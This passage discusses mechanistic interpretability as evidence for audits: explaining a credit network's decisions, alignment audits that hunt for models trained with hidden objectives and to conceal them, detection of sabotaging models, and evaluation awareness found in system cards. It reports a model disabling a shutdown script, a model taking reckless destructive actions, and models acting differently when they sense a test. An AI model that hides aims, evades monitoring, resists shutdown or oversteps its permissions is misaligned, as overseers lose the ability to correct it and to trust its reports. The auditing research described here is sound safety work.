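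If a million people then use the system once each, about ten will encounter the failure. Someone who understands the mechanism may know where to look for such failures. Wang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-2 small's reliance on repetition to predict which sentences would cause it to make errors. A tester could have found those sentences without knowing the circuit, but would have had less reason to try them.

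Internal evidence can also test a company's explanation of a decision, such as the claim that its network marked Anna down for her apparent age and not her sex. If names that suggest a particular age usually suggest a particular sex too, changing only the name may not show which one affected the result, but patching might. Audits that look inside a model for an objective its developers did not intend rely on the same reasoning. The Commission's rules on access allow this kind of work but don't specify how much weight its results should have.

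The objection that the methods are immature has good support. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Makelov and colleagues changed a network's answer through a route it does not normally use. Lawyers have similar doubts about explanation methods in general. Dhaini and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of European and German law by Benjamin Fresz and others, who found that current techniques often fell short of legal requirements, particularly in their fidelity to the model and in providing confidence estimates. An authority that accepted such an explanation as proof might approve a system based on an incorrect description.

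Many compliance claims are also negative, such as the claim that a network does not use an applicant's sex. If researchers find a feature for sex, and patching it changes many applicants' scores in the expected way, they have good evidence against the claim. If they find nothing, the network may still represent sex in a form their tools missed. For now, mechanistic evidence is better at refuting a company's claim than at confirming it. Even a refutation needs support from ordinary tests, as in Anna's case.

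Mechanistic evidence can't replace a measurement of how often a system wrongly refuses younger customers, and it doesn't cover the employees who review the refusals, so others may object that it is too narrow. It also isn't always necessary. Dhaini and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cecilia Panigutti and others, which used the example of software that monitors students during exams to illustrate how a company could provide transparency and human oversight even though the software's decisions were not inherently interpretable. These are reasons not to make mechanistic evidence compulsory for every system, but they don't rule out using it when tests leave a specific question open.

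An authority that did use it would need to settle the method before seeing any results, because Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of corrupted prompt and score can change which parts of a network seem important. A company that could make these choices afterwards could report whichever result suited it. The authority could fix the prompts, patches and score in advance and ask for every result. Outside experts would also help. Before the Commission appoints one to evaluate a general-purpose model, it must consider any contracts between the expert and the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

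## An audit for a hidden objective: what safety researchers and auditors ask

Safety researchers often want to know whether anything inside a model would make it behave badly in situations that nobody has tested. They can't check this against past outcomes, as a phone company can when it uses payment records to count the reliable customers its rule would have refused, because the harm hasn't happened yet. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how well people can answer this question by giving a model a secret aim and asking others to find it.

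### A model with a secret aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Developers adjust the language model to earn higher scores, so it can learn, for example, to add chocolate to recipes if that scores well. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents describing many such flaws, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. It began to exploit others too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The researchers also trained it to keep this aim secret.

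Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause, without knowing the hidden objective or how the model had acquired it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find it.

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, questioning the model in unusual ways and using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Since these teams had both the weights and the training data, their success doesn't show how much the features contributed. One team's failure also doesn't show that questioning alone can never work.

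Unlike people, who would remember the answer, an AI agent can start this game afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers gave the same challenge to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its features. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with its early guesses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to success.

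In one investigation, the agent combined interpretability tools with ordinary questioning. It used the tools to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often. To test this, it asked the model for advice about a trip to Switzerland. The model told it to pack bottled water, which confirmed the hypothesis.

Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates may not hold for other models. An aim that researchers planted may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

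### Comparing the tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained it not to confess. An agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could list up to ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if any was right.

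| What the agent could use | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | Found the behaviour about 37% of the time |
| A second model that wrote varied prompts | More than 50% with the two best versions |
| A model trained to answer questions about activations | Beat conversation alone on 8 of 14 behaviours in one group of models |
| Sparse autoencoders or the logit lens | Limited help overall |

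Sparse autoencoders did help with some models. One model subtly argued against AI regulation, and the agent never discovered this through conversation alone. When the agent received a list of the features most active across 50 general prompts, which included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks", it guessed that the model had unusual opinions about regulation and confirmed this with further questions.

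Often, the agent failed to identify the behaviour even though a tool's output contained enough evidence. It might use the tool only a few times, follow a false lead, or notice the behaviour and dismiss it as incidental. An explanation's value can therefore depend on its audience, even when that audience is an AI agent.

These results are consistent with the earlier finding that interpretability was key, because the agent in AuditBench had no tool for searching the training data and the hidden behaviours were different. The two studies suggest that features are a good source of ideas about what to test, but that auditors can often find the same problems without them by asking well-chosen questions.

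### Why a small cause can matter most

Most listeners want an explanation to leave out minor causes, but an auditor may be looking for one. Another model in AuditBench gave only enthusiastic feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. The mechanism behind this feedback had no effect on the model's answers to other people, so someone could correctly explain a thousand of those answers without mentioning it. Those explanations could be useless to an auditor looking for that mechanism.

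The same applies to a circuit that accounts for most of a behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit gives a good idea of why GPT-2 small chose "Mary" rather than "John". But an auditor who asks whether anything in the network could cause harm might find the answer in the part of the network that the circuit leaves out.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires an account of how a system works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An explanation of this one mistake could highlight the label, but it would not show why CLIP relied on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers later found units in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and this finding made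 similar mistakes easy to predict.

This is a good argument for studying general mechanisms. But finding one mechanism that causes mistakes doesn't rule out others, so the CLIP research falls well short of the complete account that Kästner and Crook want.

### A saboteur compared with what?

The auditor's question still has a foil, because an auditor deciding whether a model has a harmful aim needs to know how a similar model without that aim would behave.

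Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor five versions of a Claude model. They had trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, though not to hide it, and the other two were harmless. An automated system tested all five, and the auditor reviewed its results without knowing which models were which. He identified all five correctly within two hours. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model.

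The automated system's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but its summaries of thousands of conversations lost this evidence. For example, if 10 out of 2,100 conversations scored 10 for misbehaviour instead of 1, the average would rise by only 0.04. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

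The averages also show why the foil matters. All five models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the saboteurs and the harmless models would all have looked suspicious compared with it. Two saboteurs had unremarkable averages when compared with the harmless models. As in Lipton's account, the most informative comparison is with a model that differs only in whether it is a saboteur.

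### Behaviour under test and in use

An auditor may also ask why a model behaves well in a test when it might behave differently in use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to answer this by examining the model's internals. Anthropic believes this was the first such investigation of a leading model before release.

During training, Claude became more likely to remark that a test scenario looked artificial. Models rarely do anything harmful after saying this, so the tests might have made Claude seem safer than it was. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On tests for harmful behaviour, features for fake, fictional and machine-generated content were among those that strengthened most. In one set of tests, the researchers measured activations only on the prompt, before the model had written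 anything, so its own remarks could not have caused the increase.

They also exaggerated the differences between two versions of the model:

amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

Suppose an early version gives "test" a logit of 1 and "report" a logit of 5, and the final version gives them 4 and 5, so it still ranks "report" higher. With α = 1, the logit for "test" becomes 4 + (4 − 1) = 7, while the logit for "report" stays at 5, so the amplified model writes "test". The early version is the foil, and the formula magnifies what has changed since. Amplification made Claude remark on the artificial scenarios more often, and often earlier, which suggests that it may have registered some of them as tests without saying so.

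The researchers then suppressed the directions in the activations that represented awareness of being tested, to approximate how the model would behave if it thought a situation was real. Harmful behaviour increased in some scenarios, mostly because the model became more willing to follow harmful instructions, but it still did no worse than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that this awareness explained some, but not all, of the improvement over those models.

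This changes the conclusion, because someone looking only at the test scores would have attributed the whole improvement to better behaviour. But the experiment only approximates the foil, because suppressing a representation of fake or suspicious content might make a model more gullible in general, as well as less aware of tests. The researchers found no sign of strategic deception, but they warned that their experiments could not rule it out.

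Anthropic has continued to use evidence from inside its models, with varying effects on its conclusions. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability evidence indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive, which counts against the explanation that it had misunderstood what was allowed.

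In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It did so because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests, not because of findings from the activations. The document covers evidence from the models' internals in discussing how reliable the assessment is, so this evidence served mainly to check how far the other tests could be trusted.

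For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of an automated audit. In 43% of them, the model's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is strong because a model might behave better if it thinks someone is watching, or worse if it thinks nothing is real, and the 43% figure is compatible with either. To find out which happened, researchers need the foil, which is the same model's behaviour when it does not think it is being tested.

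Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, unknown problems affecting a model's behaviour everywhere are very unlikely. For severe problems that appear only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists among its limitations that some may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. A model that misbehaves only with certain users may pass many tests that should expose one that misbehaves everywhere.

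### How much understanding is enough

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete coverage. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explain why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. They count the search for a hidden objective as a good task because success requires learning something true about the model.

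Their experience with sparse autoencoders was part of the reason. In 2024 they spent much of their time making autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately, without knowing how much accuracy they needed or what they could do with it. When they tried practical tasks, the results were often disappointing. For example, classifiers built on the features generally did not perform better on unfamiliar data, although the team had predicted they would. They still consider autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody knew to look for, including hidden aims. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends collecting examples of it.

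In one of its own investigations, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems. They asked a contrastive question, whether the model was protecting itself or had some harmless reason, and answered it without examining any activations. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by instructions both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

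That approach depends on written reasoning being informative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains, and took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. Simple methods may therefore become less reliable as models improve.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he describes as his personal opinion. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger, which shows directly what the program is doing, can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also thinks that people who understand why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters because future models may be very different.

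Gao points to progress on circuits. The circuit for choosing "Mary" has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. His team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. But they did this by training new models to have simple circuits, and it is not yet clear whether the method will work on existing models. Gao also acknowledges that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding researchers have devised.

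A commenter on Gao's post doubts that the goal is attainable. To be certain of an answer about a model, a person would have to rule out any hidden structure in the network that could make it wrong. Backup heads and heads that work against the model's answer, both of which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, make this difficult even for simple behaviours. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda has also come to see no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

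The practical approach has the better record so far, and a company about to release a model doesn't have a complete account of how it works. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging all interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. But partial tools are better at revealing a harmful aim than at showing that there is none, and Gao's argument is strongest on this point. Ruling out a hidden aim requires coverage that current methods can't provide, so auditors who find nothing should report where they looked.

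### A lead and a finding

Researchers and auditors can use the same tools but need different things from them. A researcher can follow a hunch, change the question and abandon an idea that doesn't work out. Nanda's team describe Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic as unusually successful at this kind of exploration. If a researcher has ten suspicions and one is right, that may be a useful result, and AuditBench counts it as a success. But if the model had only one hidden behaviour, an auditor who reported all ten would have made at least nine false accusations.

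An auditor therefore has to decide which suspicions the evidence supports and state how sure they are, as the auditor of the five Claude models did. Other people then need a way to check the result. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announces an open-source replication of the model with the secret aim, and Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and their agent. Anyone with enough computing power can test whether the same methods work on these models. But outsiders can't normally examine Claude's weights, so they can't check what Anthropic found inside Claude.

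Outside evaluators often have less to work with. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.2 could carry out AI research. METR had access to the model through Anthropic's interface and received some information from the company, which did not pay for the work. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based partly on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. Because METR published these conditions, readers can see which parts of its judgement depend on what Anthropic told it.

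Being able to question a model might not be enough to find a hidden aim, since the only team limited to questioning Marks and colleagues' model failed. The European Commission has the power to demand a model's weights for its own experts. This could give an outside auditor what the three successful teams had, provided that the experts could also search the training data.

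## The proposal that one mechanistic account can answer every audience

An auditor, a regulator and an applicant who was refused a phone contract may all ask different questions about the same model. But the model has one set of weights and does one calculation for each input. Perhaps researchers could work out a complete mechanistic account once and give each person the part that matters to them. On this proposal, the content of the account depends only on the network, and the audience affects only how much of it a person hears.

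### The ideal text

The philosopher Peter Railton defended a similar idea about science in general. In *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981), he imagined an ideal text for each event that needs explaining. For a chance event, the text contains a derivation of a law from deeper theory, the conditions, a calculation of the event's probability, and a statement that the event happened. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the text contains all the causes and laws relevant to the outcome.

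Hardly anyone needs the whole text. For Railton, a statement is explanatory to the extent that it reduces someone's uncertainty about what the text contains, so explanations lie on a scale. "The rock contains uranium" gives one central part of the text about why a Geiger counter is clicking. Another of his examples ranks higher because it gives an exact probability. A herbicide cut a milkweed plant's chance of lasting the day from 0.9999 to 0.05, and the plant survived by luck. A physics textbook ranks much higher still. People give shorter versions because the listener already knows a lot, knows too little, isn't interested or has no time, but the text itself stays the same. The philosopher Michael Strevens likewise separates the facts that explain an event from people's habits in communicating them.

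Defenders of this view can reply to van Fraassen's objection that the physician's and the town planner's explanations of a road death can't be added together. A complete text could describe what would have happened with the shrubs cut, with better brakes, and with both, and each expert's explanation would be a different part of it.

The proposal looks even stronger for a neural network than for a road death. Nobody can replay the crash, but developers have all of the network's weights and can repeat any of its calculations exactly.

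### One explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour. A network that does well on unfamiliar data must have learned regularities from its training data, which leave structure inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the ur-explanation (from the German prefix for "original") as the idealised explanation of a model's behaviour on a given range of inputs, in terms of the structures the model has learned.

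The ur-explanation consists of computations over representations. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a pattern of activations as a representation of some property if it meets three conditions:

- information: the pattern carries information about the property;
- use: the network relies on that information in its task;
- misrepresentation: an intervention on the pattern can make the network mistake an input for one with the property.

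In the toy network for spiders and beetles, the eye unit carries information that the network doesn't use. The leg unit meets all three conditions, since patching it made the network label a spider as a beetle.

Their test of faithfulness compares an explanation with the network at every layer. Suppose the explanation predicts activations sᵢ at layer i, and the network's real activations there are xᵢ. The explanation is faithful over a range of inputs D to the extent that:

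sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at each layer i, for inputs in D

An account meets a weaker standard, behavioural faithfulness, if it gives the same outputs as the network. For a spider, the toy network's last layer triples the leg unit's activation of 2 to give a score of 6. An account in which the middle layer does the tripling and the last layer copies the result would predict the right score but the wrong activation for the leg unit, 6 instead of 2. The account in which Claude carried a 1 has a similar defect, because it gives the right sum but by steps that researchers did not find.

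To support the claim that there is only one ur-explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend the truth of successful scientific theories. They apply it twice. First, networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their internal structure did not correspond, at least roughly, to real regularities, so there is an ur-explanation to find. Second, if a researcher's explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations are representations, it would be a miracle if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation. They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined, and add in one short sentence that ur-explanations are unique.

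The argument gives some reason to think that a successful explanation has latched on to something real. Uniqueness needs a further premise, that two different explanations could not both succeed, and the layer-by-layer test doesn't supply it. Suppose the activation at some layer is (3, 1). One researcher describes it with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (1, 1) and (1, −1):

3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

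2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1)

Both descriptions fit perfectly, and each pair of features can also reproduce any other pair of numbers. If the researchers agreed to prefer whichever description uses fewer features at a time, their choice would depend on which inputs are more common. The activation (2, 0) needs one feature in the first description and two in the second, while (2, 2) needs two in the first and one in the second.

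A complete record of the calculation also receives a perfect score, because it contains the activations themselves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a proof that the network gives a certain output for a certain input. They say it is usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

### Whether the best explanation depends on who asks

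The same paper holds that the best explanation is relative to the interpreter in two ways. It is value-laden, because the right amount of detail depends on what someone wants to do. A person who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than one who wants to steer a model roughly. It is also theory-laden, because it depends on the concepts and assumptions the interpreter starts with. For example, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that few features are active at once and that each lies along a direction in the activations, even though the method may seem to find features from the data alone.

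This need not contradict uniqueness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness without mentioning an interpreter, so they could say that each network has one underlying explanation and that different people need different extracts from it. That reading accounts well for most of what they say about values, since an engineer and an applicant can want different amounts of detail from the same explanation.

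It works less well for the ur-explanation. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. An idealised explanation leaves things out, so it too needs a scale. At the finest scale, it is just the record of the whole calculation, including the noise. At any coarser scale, someone has to decide what counts as noise, and that decision affects the extracts everyone else takes from the ur-explanation.

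Theory causes a similar difficulty, since researchers with different assumptions may find different features. A defender of the proposal can reply that only one set of features is real and that poor assumptions hide it. This reply is coherent, but it doesn't help an audience until someone can tell which set is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that no general method could find explanations that are optimal for every purpose, and they don't claim that one account would suit everybody.

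### More than one way to divide a network

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise the assumption they call the "One True Decomposition". They cite feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder produces fewer, broader features or more numerous, narrower ones depending on how researchers set it up, with no principled way to choose between them. They think this may be normal, though many researchers treat it as a fault in the tool. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is the only correct one. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

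Broad and narrow features can both be right, as a map of a country and a map of a city can. Other disagreements are harder to reconcile. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two papers that proposed mechanisms for the same model on the same algorithmic task. Each explanation seemed valid, but the two were inconsistent, so they can't both be part of one true account.

To choose between such rivals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list the qualities that make an explanation likely to be true. One of them, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. They score an explanation E by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity:

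score(E) = log P(data | E) − complexity(E)

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise its score. This criterion penalises an account that has been patched up to fit awkward results. But two very different explanations could each score higher than all slight variations of themselves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also discuss three ways to measure simplicity and acknowledge that different measures may rank explanations differently.

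Experiments on real models raise similar doubts. A smaller circuit scored even better than Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing "Mary", and Zhang and Nanda found that which part of a network seems most important can depend on the measure. Such results show that passing a standard test is not enough to identify a single best description of the network, though they don't prove that none exists.

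Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. Researchers often start with a favourite unit, such as a neuron, a feature or an attention head, and assume that the behaviour is organised at that level because their method found something there. Neuroscientists have learned to be careful about this assumption. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, they can still read information about an animal's task from the combined activity of many neurons after excluding those that individually respond to the task.

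Under their procedure, a researcher picks a candidate unit and asks whether the network uses the information in it, what job it does, and how that job fits with those of other units. The researcher then checks what stays the same when the method or the model changes, and reconsiders the unit. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithm a circuit carries out can stay fairly constant across training and model size while the components that implement it change. They also report that separately trained autoencoders may find different individual features that occupy the same subspace. In the earlier example, suppose each activation had a third number that both researchers' features left at zero. The researchers would disagree about the features but agree that the features lie in the plane of the first two numbers.

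A more modest version of the proposal could aim for an account of what stays the same across methods. Such an account could serve many audiences even if no list of features is final. But it would be more abstract, and an engineer who wants to patch a particular component would still need the details that vary between methods.

### What a listener can do with an extract

Nobody would read the whole mechanistic account. The house-fire model penalizes longer messages, so a full account can be a worse answer than four words about thatch. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the example of a rejected applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important factors, when an extra $200 of income alone would have changed the decision. They also note that details useful to developers may overwhelm end users, while a simplified version may not satisfy a regulator.

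Railton could accept all of this, because he never suggested reading out the ideal text. The burden of long messages rules out giving everyone the same message, but every message could still be drawn from one source.

But the source does not determine which passage to choose. Citing the thatch and citing the drought removed the same amount of Bob's uncertainty about the fire, yet one answer helped him and the other misled him about his roof. The Stanford Encyclopedia article also points out, as Railton recognised, that if the ideal text for a radioactive decay is more than 100 words long, merely saying so reduces a listener's uncertainty about the text and therefore counts as explaining the decay.

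In a partial reply, Railton warns against treating every virtue of an explanation as an explanatory virtue, since one explanation may be easier to translate into modern Greek than another without being a better explanation. On this view, Alice's answer about the thatch is more useful to Bob but no more explanatory. This keeps the theory simple, but anyone who has to answer a real question still needs a second theory to decide what to say.

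"My knee hit the desk" explains to most people why an inkwell fell over, even though neither speaker nor listener may know any of the laws in the ideal text. It is therefore hard to see how those laws could give the listener understanding. The short answer has to do so through something the listener can grasp.

Some of a network's concepts may have no such short form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts "alien" if they matter to a network's calculations but people can't understand them. The weak version of their principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems. They regard this as necessary for the field to succeed but don't argue that it is true. Even the strong version is only that people could understand everything important given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools, which someone with a one-page refusal letter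 is unlikely to have.

### Questions that the network cannot answer

Mechanistic interpretability, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, explains models and not the systems built around them. A language model produces probabilities for the next token. A larger program then chooses a token and may also search the web, call other models or apply rules its owners wrote. According to Martens and colleagues, such systems often include guard rails, blacklists and complicated logic that turns predictions into actions.

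Even the choice of a single word can depend on something outside the network. Suppose a network gives "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "tea" if the number is below 0.6. It draws 0.83, so it writes "coffee". A user asks why it wrote "coffee" rather than "tea". The logits explain only why "tea" was more likely. Railton held that when an outcome is truly random, there is no reason why it happened rather than its alternative, and we should not claim to give one. A computer usually generates random numbers by a fixed procedure, so here there is a reason, but a description of the network would not include it.

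Railton's ideal text is much larger than an ur-explanation. A complete causal history of a refusal would include the training data, the developers' decisions and the employee who reviewed the case. Even that history would leave some questions unanswered.

| Question | Would an account of the network answer it? | Would a complete causal history answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the network give this applicant a low score? | Yes | Yes |
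| Why did the chatbot write the less likely word? | Only in part | Yes |
| Why did training produce a network that relies on addresses? | No | Yes |
| Why did employees reverse more refusals for older customers? | No | Yes |
| Should a missed payment cost an applicant 10 points? | No | No, though it would supply evidence |

Martens and colleagues distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "Why am I not credit-worthy?" The second question is about the applicant's finances and prospects. A model can predict well from stand-ins for the real causes, so a perfect account of the model might reveal little about why the applicant would struggle to repay.

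### People who change roles

If one explanation can't serve everyone, a company might write a separate one for each audience. The transparency standard IEEE P7001 takes a similar approach, setting out what each of five groups needs, including end users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the standard.

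Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, found that people do not stay in such groups. They interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, for 23 minutes on average. All but two had experience in more than one role. One interviewee used a tool for analysis and then had to explain its answer to a commander. The interviewee would change an input to see what happened, or repeat the analysis by hand, and would stop using a tool they still didn't understand. They needed one kind of explanation to understand the tool themselves and a different kind to give the commander.

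The interviews also undermined the assumption that each role has its own needs, since people in different roles sometimes wanted the same thing explained in the same way. Only three interviewees said explicitly that they wanted to know how the AI works, and several said they didn't need to know. Eleven wanted to learn about the data or see how the system behaved in more situations. Five complained that the explanations they encountered were never at the right level of detail. Thirteen talked about what other people needed to understand, which the researchers had not expected to hear so often.

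Hoffman and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts. All had postgraduate degrees and 16 were men, so the results can't show what someone like CK would want after a refusal. They are still good evidence against fixed categories, because if even experienced professionals switch roles, a label such as "end user" is a poor guide to what someone will ask next. *Beyond expertise and roles* (2021) instead proposes describing what a person knows separately from what they need.

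In practice, companies have often served only one audience. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, drew on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations and found that most of the explanation tools then in use helped engineers debug their models, while few explanations reached the people the models affected. A single account might easily serve mainly engineers too if they wrote it and chose its contents.

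IEEE P7001's highest level for end users is an explanation that adapts continually to the user's needs and situation. This avoids guessing what each group will ask, but it requires producing a new answer every time.

### Asking a graph in plain language

Automated systems have begun to do this. An attribution graph is a map of the causal links between features that lead from a prompt to an output, like the one behind the two paths for 36 + 59. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) introduced a team of AI agents that uses the graph to answer ordinary questions, such as whether misleading features drove a prediction. The agents follow links from feature to feature, and the system needs no extra training. For each type of task, the agents receive written instructions and tools, which can include one for strengthening or weakening a feature in the model.

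The researchers tested it on three tasks:

- detecting when misleading features influence a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations;
- getting a model to reveal something that its training had taught it to withhold;
- finding internal changes that make a model ignore its safety training.

On each task, Circuit Oracle performed at least as well as specialised methods that did not use the graph. It is the closest system yet to Railton's picture, in which one detailed source supplies a different extract for each question. Where it only matched a specialised method, however, the graph made the system more flexible but not more accurate.

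All three are researchers' tasks with results that someone can check, such as whether the model reveals its secret. A user who asks why a chatbot recommended one treatment over another has no known answer to check the explanation against. A good score on these tasks also doesn't show that the user would understand the explanation or act on it sensibly.

The agents can partly check the extract themselves. If they report that a prediction depends on a certain feature, they can weaken the feature and see whether the prediction changes. This test would expose many false claims but not omissions. An answer that cites an applicant's income could pass every such test while leaving out a feature for her sex that mattered just as much.

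Other automated methods have the same weakness. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model to sort features into meaningful groups. On questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, the model recovered a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. The researchers knew in advance what the step should be. They then produced 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text, where nobody knew what to expect, and a language model chose which ones deserved a person's attention. If the model passed over an important graph, no person would see the mistake.

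Extracts can also lose a lot. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, shrank graphs by grouping features that behave alike. Their post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports average scores of 0.53 and 0.83 on two simple circuits about capitals. The lower score is roughly the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that runs entirely through features in the extract. The higher score is roughly the share of the inputs to those features that the extract accounts for. An extract that misses nearly half of the influence may be fine for a curious user, but not for an auditor, who needs coverage.

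A listener with relevant expertise could help check a model's reasoning. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes an agent that takes a family doctor's correction in plain language, forms a hypothesis about which parts of the model contain the faulty assumption, and adjusts them. The doctor can tell that the medical reasoning is wrong, but someone else would have to check whether the agent has found the right parts of the network.

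### One body of evidence, several explanations

The proposal conflates sharing evidence with sharing an explanation. The evidence includes the weights, the activations, the results of patching, the training records and the logs of the wider system. An explanation selects from this evidence to answer somebody's question. The arguments give good support to sharing the evidence but very little to sharing the explanation.

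A network gave Anna's application 3 points fewer than Andreas's. Suppose experts patch the features for sex and age across 1,000 similar pairs of applications, and only the patches for sex close the gap. An engineer needs to know which feature to examine and at which layer. A court needs the results for all 1,000 pairs and the tests that might have given a different answer. Anna needs to hear that the network gave her a lower score because it inferred from her name that she was a woman. These three explanations differ in length and vocabulary, but they rest on the same experiments.

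It is harder to tell different people incompatible stories when their explanations draw on shared evidence than when each explanation is separate, with no common record behind it. If the company told Anna that her age was the reason and told the regulator that it was her address, an expert could test both claims on the same network.

A shared source has the disadvantage of spreading its errors to every audience. If the replacement model behind an attribution graph is inaccurate, the engineer, the court and Anna may all receive the same wrong explanation, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The common record should therefore include tests on the original network and results from more than one method, with the settings used for each. It should also keep rival explanations that fit the evidence equally well, so that later experiments can distinguish between them.
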